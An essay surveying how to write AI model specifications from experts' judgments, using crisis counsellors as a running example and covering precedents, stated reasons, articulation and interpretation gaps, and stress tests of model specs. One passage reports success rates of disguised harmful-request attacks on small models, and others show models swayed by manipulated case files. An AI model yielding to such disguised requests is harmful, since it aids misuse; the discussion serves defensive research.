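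When the disagreement comes from missing context, a conditional rule is better than either. The counsellors might agree that the chatbot should stop mentioning hotlines if the man is low but safe, and should bring them up again if he says something that suggests immediate danger. They don't have to settle how much his wishes count in general. But the rule only works if the chatbot can tell which situation it is in, and the counsellors may still disagree about what it should do when it can't.

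If the experts disagree on principle, the team can write a separate specification for each outlook. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their outlook before they start rating, so that developers can separate the ratings by outlook. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its work. Choosing whom to weight is much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developers can't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in danger. Someone would still have to choose the default. With only twelve counsellors, each specification might also rest on the judgment of six people or fewer.

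Recording dissent is the easiest remedy, and it can be combined with all the others. The team can keep the vote next to each label, so that a developer can give a seven-to-five verdict less weight in training than a unanimous one. Jafari and colleagues also want strong disagreement to trigger human review or more conservative behaviour by the chatbot. Human review makes sense where someone is available. Asking for conservative behaviour is less helpful, because the psychiatrists disagreed about what that would mean. A might accept a bland reply that sends the user elsewhere, but B would count it as a failure if the person gave up on seeking help.

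### Peer review among inspectors

Counsellors can also review one another's judgments regularly after the rules are finished. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, tested this with food-safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. He randomly assigned half the staff to peer review for about four months. Once a week, these inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, scored violations separately and compared results. The department used the disagreements to choose topics for weekly training and to write guidance.

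The inspectors disagreed in 60 percent of the joint inspections, although they had seen identical conditions. An inspection covers many items, so this doesn't mean that they disagreed on 60 percent of individual judgments. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that inspectors cited major items differently even when they agreed about the food risks. Ho reports that two inspectors in one restaurant saw the same Caesar dressing made with raw egg and disagreed about whether to cite it. Inspectors sometimes also disagreed about how large a risk was.

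Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that staff had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17 to 19 percent more violations and appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors, though substantial variation remained. The increase came from those who had previously been reluctant to cite anything. They may have learned to notice real hazards or adopted their stricter colleagues' habits, and the consistency figures can't show which.

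Each month, pairs of counsellors could judge the same 20 new replies separately, compare their verdicts and bring any disagreements they can't resolve to the group. Like the inspectors, they would probably find sentences in the guideline that they had understood differently. But the inspectors already had a health code to apply, so we can learn little from the trial about disputes over what the rules should be.

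An older experiment comes closer to such disputes. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to discuss the sentences they were considering. According to Ho, one of the Detroit judges reported that these meetings affected a third of sentencing decisions. Peers can evidently influence such decisions, which involve views about punishment as well as facts. As in a Delphi study, though, some judges may have changed their decisions to conform.

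## Decided cases and stated reasons as alternatives to bare rules

Experts who can't agree on a rule can still agree about a case, as all twelve counsellors did about the reply to the woman who gave away her dog. The drafting team could give the interpreter the decided cases themselves. It could also keep the rules and write down the reason for each one, so that the interpreter can consult that reason when a rule fits badly.

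A precedent is a past case, with its verdict, that someone uses to decide a new one. Deciding by rule means checking whether the new case meets stated conditions, while deciding by analogy means finding past cases that resemble it in the ways that matter and giving it the same verdict. Suppose a man writes to a chatbot that he can't go on. The next week he says he has given his guitar to his nephew and feels lighter, and the chatbot tells him that sounds lovely. A reader using the counsellors' rule about sudden calm has to decide whether feeling lighter counts as calm, while a reader using the case about the dog has to decide whether the gift of the guitar makes this case similar enough to get the same verdict.

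### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, turned analogy into a procedure that either a person or a language model can follow:

1. Retrieve. Software converts the text of every case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. Select. The person or model marks which of these apply to the new case and which differ from it in some critical way.
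3. Decide. The most common verdict among the selected cases becomes the new verdict. The closest case breaks a tie, or decides alone if none of the 15 applies.

With five retrieved cases instead of 15, the reply about the guitar might go like this:

| Past case | Counsellors' verdict | Applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate woman gives away her dog, feels calm; chatbot is glad | Harmful | Yes |
| Desperate man gives away his record collection; chatbot praises his generosity | Harmful | Yes |
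| Desperate man gives an old coat to charity; chatbot calls it kind | Acceptable | Yes |
| Woman with no sign of distress sells her piano; chatbot congratulates her | Acceptable | No |
| Woman feels calm after a good week of treatment; chatbot is glad | Acceptable | No |

The new reply counts as harmful by a two-to-one vote of the selected cases. A vote of all five cases would have made it acceptable by three to two, so the result depends on the second step.

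Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. In one, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from one of three forums, and the correct answer was what the forum's moderators had actually done. In the other, 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. Some of them had seen toxic posts but never been a target, and the rest had also been targets. The correct answer was the average rating from people with the same experience in an earlier study. Participants had either past cases or written guidelines to work from. The researchers also gave both tasks to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with past cases:

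| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen them and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

All the gains are statistically significant except the two for r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute.

This comes close to measuring the articulation gap directly, because it compares how well a community's past verdicts and its stated criteria guide new verdicts. But the criteria were ordinary forum rules and rating instructions, so a guideline as detailed as Cisco's might have narrowed the gap. The Reddit samples were also very small, with participants judging 30 comments from r/AmItheAsshole, 20 from r/Games and only 10 from r/Coronavirus.

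The gains for people appeared only when the precedents were binding, meaning that the vote settled the verdict. After selecting the cases that applied, participants also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the vote. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people who had read the guidelines. Participants were apparently better at recognising a relevant case than at drawing the right conclusion from it. A team that just shows its labellers similar cases may therefore gain little.

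On r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's moderators are unusually permissive, even about ambiguous comments such as those suspected of being made up, which leaves less ambiguity to resolve. That could explain why the vote didn't help, but not why reading the cases did, unless participants noticed how lenient the moderators were and adjusted their verdicts.

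### Newer models and precedents

Models newer than GPT-4 Turbo can respond to precedents quite differently. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a written policy, a borderline request, such as one for a refund, and three nearly identical past cases. They then changed only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve". This raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points, and three smaller or mid-sized Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded decisions. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

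That isn't necessarily a fault, because every model was instructed to decide by the written criteria. The results were more worrying when the past cases had no recorded decision. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. When the past cases described rentals with no water at all, DeepSeek called the problem a minor inconvenience and refused. All six Claude and GPT models showed the same kind of contrast, with approval rates 13 to 41 percentage points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they didn't. In the same way, the reply to the woman with the dog might look harmless next to replies that describe a suicide method.

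Retrieving cases with correct decisions lowered Opus 5.5's agreement with human annotators by 20 points and Sol's by 15. Most of these requests were close calls that the policy didn't directly settle, so the annotators' answers are open to dispute. Still, a drafting team can't assume that a stronger model will use a case file as the counsellors intend. Chen and Zhang's binding vote avoids part of the problem, because the model only judges which cases apply and a simple count produces the verdict. Yao and colleagues did not test it.

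Precedents can also help when used alongside written rules. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but return only a choice or a probability. Each had to name the rule that a post broke, or answer that it broke none. Adding the five most similar past decisions to the full set of rules raised Jev's accuracy from 53 to 65 percent on six large Reddit forums and from 29 to 52 percent on Facebook's hate-speech policy. Laya's accuracy fell by about a point on the Reddit forums and rose only from 6 to 16 percent on the Facebook policy.

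### Varying a case one feature at a time

A file of past cases covers only the situations that came up. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes filling the gaps deliberately. The researchers collected 33 requests for legal advice, such as one from the owner of a mobile game company who sells user data and wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate, from a refusal to specific advice, and named the facts their judgment depended on. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether minors play and whether its advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the request that differed in one of these facts. In the last step, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of answer would be.

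The counsellors could judge every case themselves, since the specification is supposed to capture their expertise. The team might vary the dog case by changing why the woman gave the dog away, how recently she was desperate, or whether she mentions plans for next week. If the verdict changes when she says her new flat doesn't allow pets, the team has found a feature that affects the judgment, even if no counsellor had mentioned it.

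With five features and three versions of each, changing one feature at a time takes 11 cases (the original plus two alternatives for each feature), while testing every combination would take 243. The shorter list can miss effects that depend on a combination of features. For example, a new flat would explain the gift unless the woman has also written goodbye letters. The team could add combinations where the counsellors hesitate.

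Feng and colleagues describe a way of building a repository but don't test whether it improves a model. Caputo notes that the researchers had not yet used the approach to train a model.

### Principles and analogies in law

Caputo compares this choice between principles and cases with a dispute between two legal theorists. Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should first rule out interpretations that don't fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the community's practice in the best moral light. Cass Sunstein gave priority to judgments about particular cases. In his account, lawyers draw modest principles from those judgments and extend them by analogy. Caputo matches Dworkin's theory to constitutional AI and Sunstein's to case repositories.

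People can accept an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. This explains how the counsellors can be unanimous about the dog case but divided about the rule. Those who backed the rule about sudden calm had two different reasons for it, and a case file can include the dog case without settling which reason is right.

A strong reply from Dworkin's side is that examples don't determine their own meaning. People in one community take off their hats to show respect in prayer, and people in another cover their heads. Someone who didn't know that both customs express respect would think they contradict each other. Likewise, the counsellors might approve when a chatbot asks one person directly about suicide and approaches another gently. An interpreter needs to know that both replies are meant to keep the person talking.

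Caputo therefore recommends using both. People would choose principles, a model would generate cases that test them, and people would decide those cases and explain their verdicts. Where people who favour different principles reach the same verdict, that verdict would become a fixed point for later cases. Caputo also objects to letting experts choose which features to vary, because this excludes everyone else's view of what matters. The objection has less force when the rules are meant to capture the community's expertise, but twelve counsellors can still overlook a feature that a former caller would notice.

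### What a reason adds to a rule

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on reasons than on precedents. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that its earlier principles included choosing the least racist or sexist response, but did not explain why. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and compares this to trusting experienced professionals instead of giving them rigid checklists.

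Anthropic keeps some firm rules, which it calls hard constraints. One is a ban on helping with biological weapons, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated. It tries to explain its reasons even for the hard constraints.

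A reason can supply some of what a rule leaves out. Suppose the counsellors add "because unexplained calm can mean that someone has decided to die" to their rule about sudden calm. An interpreter can now see that a clear biopsy result matters because it explains the calm. The reason also covers people the rule doesn't mention, such as a man who never says he is calm but has just written letters to all his friends.

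But the four counsellors who want a safety check for anyone recently desperate would have written a different reason, and the biopsy reply would count as harmful under theirs. The team can't write the explanation until the counsellors settle this disagreement, which a case file could leave open. The stated reason may also be a sincere mistake of the kind Nisbett and Wilson documented, and an interpreter that generalises from it will repeat the mistake in situations the original rule never covered.

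A reason can be correct without showing how much weight it deserves. If the man with the guitar asks the chatbot to stop checking on him, the reason for the rule explains why it should continue, but not when his wishes should prevail. An interpreter can also justify ignoring a rule by deciding that this person is obviously fine. That is a good argument for writing the counsellors' most serious prohibitions, such as the one on describing a suicide method, as firm rules.

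### Objections to relying on cases

Decided cases can pass on past mistakes. When Yao and colleagues reversed the decisions stored in a case file, DeepSeek's approvals moved 25 points towards the wrong decisions. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents can also reproduce a platform's old biases. Even verdicts that were right at the time can go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how assistants anchored to people's past values could keep those people from adapting to new circumstances. The model concerns personal assistants, so it supports the worry about case files only indirectly.

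The obvious remedy is to let the community overrule its precedents. Lu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Case as Judge* (2026) at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, using posts about hostility between men and women. Their system labels a post by a vote among the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided ones. A change of policy altered the correct label for a fifth of all the posts in the study. After the researchers updated the labels in the library, average precision (the share of posts given a label that deserve it) fell only from 84.6 to 82.9 percent. For a fine-tuned classifier, it fell from 77.2 to 65.1 percent. But the new policy consisted of four written exemptions, and experts had to work out which posts each one covered. Twelve counsellors could re-judge 200 replies in a few days, but they would probably also start with a rule for deciding which verdicts to reconsider.

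Two hundred cases also cover very little, and a method that always follows the nearest case will decide a post even when no stored case is relevant. Lu and colleagues handle this better than Chen and Zhang do. Their system ignores any stored case whose similarity to the post is below that case's minimum, and it sends the post to a human reviewer if no case qualifies. They also advise against storing many near-identical cases, which can outweigh all the others and multiply the effect of a single labelling error.

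Deciding what makes two cases similar is a harder problem. Caputo cites Sunstein's concession that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so analogy needs a theory of which resemblances count. Lu and colleagues' results show that the basis for comparison matters. Of the posts their system labelled unsafe, 67 percent were unsafe when it compared raw text, and 88 percent were when it compared structured descriptions that kept the risky phrases, topic and main claim. Choosing what to put in those descriptions requires a judgment about relevance. For the counsellors, a search by wording might match the woman's message with cheerful posts about rehoming pets, when the best precedent is the case of the student who paid his debts.

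Outsiders can challenge a written rule more easily than 40,000 decisions. A case file makes individual verdicts easier to dispute if the system records which precedents it used, as Chen and Zhang's does. A critic can then argue that a precedent doesn't apply, for example because the guitar case isn't like the dog case. This works only if the critic can see the cases, and a hotline can't publish real conversations with people in crisis. It could publish invented versions that the counsellors have judged separately. Someone who objects to the general policy would still need a written statement of it.

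### Putting rules, reasons and cases together

Many of these weaknesses are reasons to combine the methods, as Claude's constitution already does to some extent. Shany points out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution contains definitions, many examples of decisions, ranked priorities and hard constraints as well as broad principles.

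*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared training with detailed safety rules to training with a few simple rules and illustrative cases. The researchers had small open models write out their reasoning about 500 harmful requests using one approach or the other, then trained the models on the results. They then attacked the models with disguised requests. One type of attack succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B 44 percent of the time before training, 38 percent after training with detailed rules, and 30 percent after training with simple rules and cases. For Deepthought-8B, the figures were 84, 80 and 79 percent, so simple rules and cases hardly helped more than detailed rules. Both models also stayed more helpful on safe requests when trained with simple rules and cases than with detailed rules.

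The version with cases also had fewer rules, so the experiment can't show whether the cases helped or the long rules did harm. The models were also small and old, and the researchers judged them against general safety benchmarks rather than against a community's verdicts.

A combined specification for the counsellors might have a few firm prohibitions, a larger set of rules with reasons, and several decided cases under each rule. At least one of those cases should be a reply that seems to break the rule but that the counsellors accept, to show where the rule stops. Each case should include the counsellors' votes, the date and any reason they agree on. The specification also has to state whether a rule or a precedent prevails when they conflict, because the models that Yao and colleagues tested differed in how they treated precedents. The 100 held-out replies and any variations on them must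 stay out of the case file, or the interpreter could match the counsellors' verdicts just by looking up a near-copy.

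## What is lost between the judgment, the text and the model's reading of it

A model could follow the counsellors' finished specification carefully and still misjudge many of the held-out replies. The counsellors may have left out a criterion they use (the articulation gap), or the model may have read ambiguous text in a way they didn't intend (the interpretation gap). More interviews or cases could supply missing criteria, while unclear wording needs definitions and examples, so a drafting team should measure the two gaps separately as far as it can.

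### How to calculate the two gaps

The articulation gap is a difference between two accuracies on the same held-out cases:

articulation gap = accuracy from past verdicts − accuracy from stated criteria

Suppose a model is given the 200 earlier replies with the counsellors' verdicts but not the written criteria, and correctly predicts their majority verdict on 82 of the 100 held-out replies. Model A, which has only the written criteria, predicts it correctly on 70. The articulation gap is the difference, 12 percentage points. If 200 verdicts were too few to learn from, the gap could be negative even if the counsellors hadn't put everything into words.

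The interpretation gap is harder to measure, because nobody can see directly what a reader adds to a text. Disagreement between readers gives a minimum:

interpretation gap ≥ share of cases on which readers of the same text disagree

Model B reads the same criteria as Model A and matches the counsellors on 72 replies. Despite their similar scores, the two models give different verdicts on 16 replies, so on at least those the outcome depends on which model reads the criteria. Both are wrong about another 21, and some of these mistakes may come from a shared misreading. A model can also give different verdicts when it reads the same text twice, so the team should run each one more than once to see how much of the disagreement is noise.

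The two gaps overlap because somebody has to read the criteria to predict a verdict from them. If the counsellors' only criterion were "The reply is harmful", a model that had read thousands of clinical texts might still predict their verdicts fairly well. The articulation gap would then look small, even though nearly all of each verdict would come from the model and not from the criterion.

### Programs, stated criteria and trained models

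Chen and Zhang's comparison of precedents with forum rules came close to measuring an articulation gap, while Cho and colleagues rated replies instead of checking verdicts. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a much larger scale in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. Each text had already received a real verdict, such as maintainers merging a code change or readers upvoting a story. They defined 42 prediction tasks, but their main comparisons use only the 28 for which they had a fully trained model.

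They predicted the verdicts in three ways:

- Programs. Short pieces of code check what a computer can verify, such as whether a code change passes its tests.
- Stated criteria. A language model also scores each text on criteria written in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. Another model learns how to combine all the scores.
- Full training. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns from the texts and their verdicts. The researchers trained one version on the text alone and another on the text plus the criterion scores, and used the better result.

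Most of the criteria came from automatic searches, in which a language model read texts alongside their verdicts and proposed what distinguished them. The researchers also used 53,413 criteria that people had written for online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

A trained model can predict the verdict from spurious cues that have nothing to do with quality. To look for these cues, the researchers scrambled texts and tested whether the model could still predict the verdict. Horror prompts, for instance, might attract both first-person stories and more upvotes, so the researchers also checked whether a feature still mattered when other cues were held fixed. They then asked a language model whether each feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances.

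They dealt with each cue in one of three ways. If a cue appeared in more than 60 percent of the data, they compared only texts that had the same value for it, such as texts of similar length. They deleted cues that were easy to remove, such as signatures and links, and adjusted the models' scores statistically for the rest. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the successful jokes and 15 percent of the others, and it detected the mark.

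### One task worked through

On the forum r/WritingPrompts, people post short stories and readers vote on them. The model's task is to distinguish stories with many upvotes from stories with few. Spangher and colleagues measure success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

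Programs reached 0.609, stated criteria 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The recoverable signal is the amount by which the trained model beats guessing, or 0.792 − 0.5 = 0.292. Stated criteria capture 0.165 of that:

articulated share = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

relative gap = (0.792 − 0.665) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 43%

The 43 percent is a share of what the trained model could predict, not of all the votes. It doesn't mean that the criteria get 43 percent of stories wrong. The same calculation for other tasks gives very different results:

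| Task | Programs | Stated criteria | Trained model | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Citations of a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Code change merged on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| US agency responds to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Solution resembles the reference answer (maths competitions) | 0.708 | 0.772 | 0.785 | 5% |

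The gaps were largest in peer review and creative writing, at 34 to 39 percent. In coding, mathematics, law and journalism, stated criteria generally captured at least 85 percent of the recoverable signal, though some individual tasks fell well below that.

Humour was surprisingly easy to put into words, but one of the strongest criteria for jokes was "virality/shareability". A language model that scores a joke on shareability is more or less predicting its upvotes. The model still has to work out what makes a joke shareable, so the small articulation gap for jokes hides a large interpretation gap. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that how much people can articulate depends on the judge that reads the criteria.

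### How secure the gaps are

A longer search for the missing criteria would probably help little with the stories. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668 with further searching. Better prompts for scoring the criteria would add at most 0.05 on any task, and a better judge at most 0.031. Neither would close the gap of 0.127 for stories, but several tasks in the table have gaps smaller than 0.05.

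Another explanation, which Zou and Xu (2026) argue for in *Creative Quality Alignment*, is that scoring criteria separately loses how they interact, since character shapes plot and plot shapes tone. This resembles Cheng's argument about coupled features. Zou and Xu's own experiment used about 100 expert explanations and 20 literary test items, too few to settle the matter. Spangher and colleagues tested the idea more directly by letting criteria interact in pairs and by trying several more flexible models, but the predictions didn't improve. Interactions therefore didn't account for the missing signal, at least for the criteria they had found.

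Spurious cues are a more serious problem. After the researchers adjusted the trained model's story scores for 70 such cues, its AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737. The adjusted figure would put the gap at about 30 percent, or somewhat more if the same adjustment also lowered the score for the stated criteria. The published gaps use unadjusted scores. The researchers made the adjustment for 13 tasks, and the trained model stayed ahead of the stated criteria in only three: story upvotes, paper citations and whether an agency agreed with a public comment. They consider the other ten results uninformative because the adjustment also removes genuine quality. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. This is a fair point, but the gaps in most fields are still much less certain than the one for stories.

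To find out what the criteria had missed, two people read 50 texts per task that the trained model scored much higher than the criteria did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found these qualities hard to describe in more detail. Turning what they noticed into features closed very little of the gap between the criteria and the model.

Novelty also depends on what else people have written. In the paper-citation test, the researchers kept the criteria the same but told the criteria-based model how often similar papers had been cited. This closed 46 percent of the gap, but the approach did not narrow the gap for jokes. For some judgments, then, a file of past cases may provide information that a longer list of criteria can't.

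### Larger gaps with more judges

Across the 28 tasks, gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (rank correlation 0.46). In academia, stated criteria captured 64 percent of the recoverable signal for paper prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. Spangher and colleagues connect the larger gaps in group decisions to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group's way of life.

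The correlation is weak evidence for that idea. Tasks with many judges are mostly popular votes, while those with few are mostly decisions by editors, reviewers or a single questioner. These kinds of decision differ in many other ways. For example, an editor may have to defend a choice, and so has a reason to use criteria that can be stated. The researchers accept that the number of judges may just be a proxy for the kind of decision. The correlation gives no reason to think that twelve counsellors have a larger articulation gap than six.

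### What choosing by the stated criteria loses

A developer who rewards a model for meeting stated criteria might lose whatever the criteria leave out. To look for this loss, Spangher and colleagues generated 18 replies to each prompt with several language models, added texts written by people, and had the criteria-based model and the trained model each rank the whole set. On average, the trained model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based model's ranking, while the criteria-based model's top-ranked text was at only about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. Choosing the best text by stated criteria therefore seems to sacrifice more of the unstated qualities than choosing it with the trained model sacrifices of the stated ones.

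For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and received full marks for escalation and payoff. The trained model chose a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

Nobody rated the generated texts, so this test can't show which choice readers would prefer. Part of the difference is also built into the test, because the trained model can detect most of what the criteria measure, but the criteria don't measure most of what the model can detect. Real choices give better evidence. When the two models picked different papers from the same group, the trained model's pick turned out to be the highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model's. For accepted answers on a mathematics site, the ratio was only 1.4.

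The researchers didn't train a model on either ranking, so they haven't shown that training on a rubric causes the same loss. It plausibly could, because reinforcement learning selects much more strongly than picking the best of about 20 texts does. If the counsellors' rubric rewarded warmth and asking about safety, a chatbot might learn to do both in every reply, even when asking about safety sounds like an accusation.

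### Do these results apply to harm?

None of the 42 tasks involves judging whether a text would hurt someone. The closest concern moderators' decisions to remove posts on nine Reddit forums. For four forums with longer posts, stated criteria reached an AUC of 0.606 and the trained model reached 0.889. By the formula above, the gap is 73 percent, which is larger than any in the table.

Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers fitted the same criteria to each forum separately. The AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837, with r/books the highest. The moderators of different forums cared about different things, and a single set of weights couldn't represent them all. Disagreement between communities therefore explained part of what had looked like judgment that couldn't be put into words. A team that pooled verdicts from counsellors at two hotlines could make the same mistake, so it should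 calculate the gap within each group that shares a standard.

No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so crisis counsellors who spend weeks on their criteria might capture more than an automatic search did. AUC also weights every pair of texts equally, so even a gap of 5 percent could be harmful, since it could consist entirely of cases like the woman who gave away her dog.

The counsellors also have far less data. On two question-and-answer tasks with about 24,000 answers each, the trained model's advantage over the criteria was indistinguishable from zero when it learned from an eighth of the training data, a little over 2,000 answers. Training a model on two hundred verdicts would probably not reveal a gap. The team would do better to give a capable model the past cases to consult, as in Chen and Zhang's method.

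Even a well-measured gap would not prove that the missing part is tacit. Spangher and colleagues write that theirs is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it". They define it by what a set of criteria fails to predict, and have only ruled out some other explanations. The trained model might be using something the judges could easily have named if asked, or something they never used.

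### From choices to principles and back

The algorithm in *Inverse Constitutional AI* turns people's choices between replies into principles in five steps:

1. A language model looks at a pair of replies and the one a person preferred, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
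4. A language model applies each surviving principle to every pair, marking which reply it favours or that it isn't relevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to predict the choices, or that are relevant to less than 10 percent of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the best.

The cut-off in the last step makes sense for general preferences but is dangerous for harm. If only 10 of the counsellors' 300 replies concern sudden calm, the algorithm would discard the rule about it, however accurate.

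The algorithm tests principles by how well one particular model can use them to predict the choices, so the best constitution depends on the model that will read it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* calls the result a "lossy", non-unique compression, meaning that it loses information and other lists of principles might do equally well.

In one of its experiments, the researchers reversed people's choices, so that the worse reply in each pair counted as the better one, and extracted principles from the reversed data. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27 percent of the time without any principles and 66 percent of the time with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, apparently because its own preferences still affected its choices. A specification that requires something unusual therefore tests a model's reading better than one that requires what the model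 would do anyway.

### The same principles, different decisions

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) divided the process into three steps to see where the reader influences it: proposing principles, deciding which reply each principle favours, and combining those votes into a decision. They tested six models on three sets of human preferences.

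A model that read the whole list of principles from the original method and chose between two replies matched 64.5 percent of held-out choices, where guessing would match 50 percent. A simple majority vote across those principles matched 60.7 percent. The two procedures agreed only 73 percent of the time, although they used the same principles.

A list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose the woman with the dog could receive either a warm reply or one that asks whether she is safe. Two of the counsellors' principles, on friendliness and on accepting what users say about themselves, favour the warm reply, while a third, on checking for danger, favours the question. A majority vote among the principles would select the warm reply, but a rule that puts danger first would select the question. A model that reads all three principles could choose either, and neither choice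 would be a mistake according to the list.

Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles. Their method discards weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones after looking at examples where they succeed and fail. Many of the new versions contain exceptions, such as preferring concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". The results improved most for the majority vote:

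| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Model judge and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Different models agree on which reply a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the refined principles, the model judge's lead over the majority vote almost vanished. Some of that lead probably came from judgment that the original principles didn't express. But the refinement hardly changed how often different models agreed about what a single principle favours. Adding an exception makes a principle more accurate, but a reader still has to decide when the exception applies.

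Not all of that last disagreement is about meaning. When the same model applied the original principles twice, its votes differed 19.5 percent of the time. Different models disagreed 27.8 percent of the time, so switching models accounts for only about 8 percentage points. Clifford and colleagues take this as evidence that models interpret principles differently, which seems right, but most of the disagreement would be there without a switch. The disagreement within one model could be random noise, or the principle could be so vague that even a single model doesn't interpret it consistently.

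The 35 percent of choices that the principles fail to predict doesn't measure the articulation gap either, because people's preferences are noisy and a model trained on their past choices would also miss many of them. The score also depends on both the text and its reader, as does OpenAI's 80 percent match for its Model Spec.

A drafting team that wants to know why the counsellors judge as they do can't rely only on how well a set of principles predicts their choices. Clifford and colleagues had two models extract principles from the same conversations. DeepSeek's list emphasised relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o mini's emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Yet each list predicted about 66 percent of the held-out choices.

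A flowchart that settles every combination of principles would avoid the problem, but it can quickly grow too large to be practical. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for an odd number of principles d, a decision tree that reproduces a majority vote needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree in which the first relevant principle determines the outcome needs only 59. Any flowchart short enough to read will therefore tend to let a few rules determine every outcome, even if the counsellors weigh many small considerations against one another.

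### Stress-testing a model specification

Published specifications are much longer than these lists, but they leave room for interpretation too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote tests to find where they do. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, so following the instructions conflicts with giving good business advice.

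Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

That number alone is weak evidence about any one document, because the companies train their models on different specifications. A narrower test used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the full document and decided whether each answer complied. All five models failed in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1 percent of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rules may leave no acceptable answer when five quite different answers all break them.

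Zhang and colleagues found several kinds of problem by reading such cases:

- Contradiction. The Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information. For some research questions, either answer broke one of the two principles.
- Ambiguity. Models had to take an objective point of view, but answers about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions disagreed about what an objective view would be.
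- Missing detail. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, some models only refused, while others also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges passed both kinds of answer, so the Spec didn't distinguish a useful refusal from a bare one.

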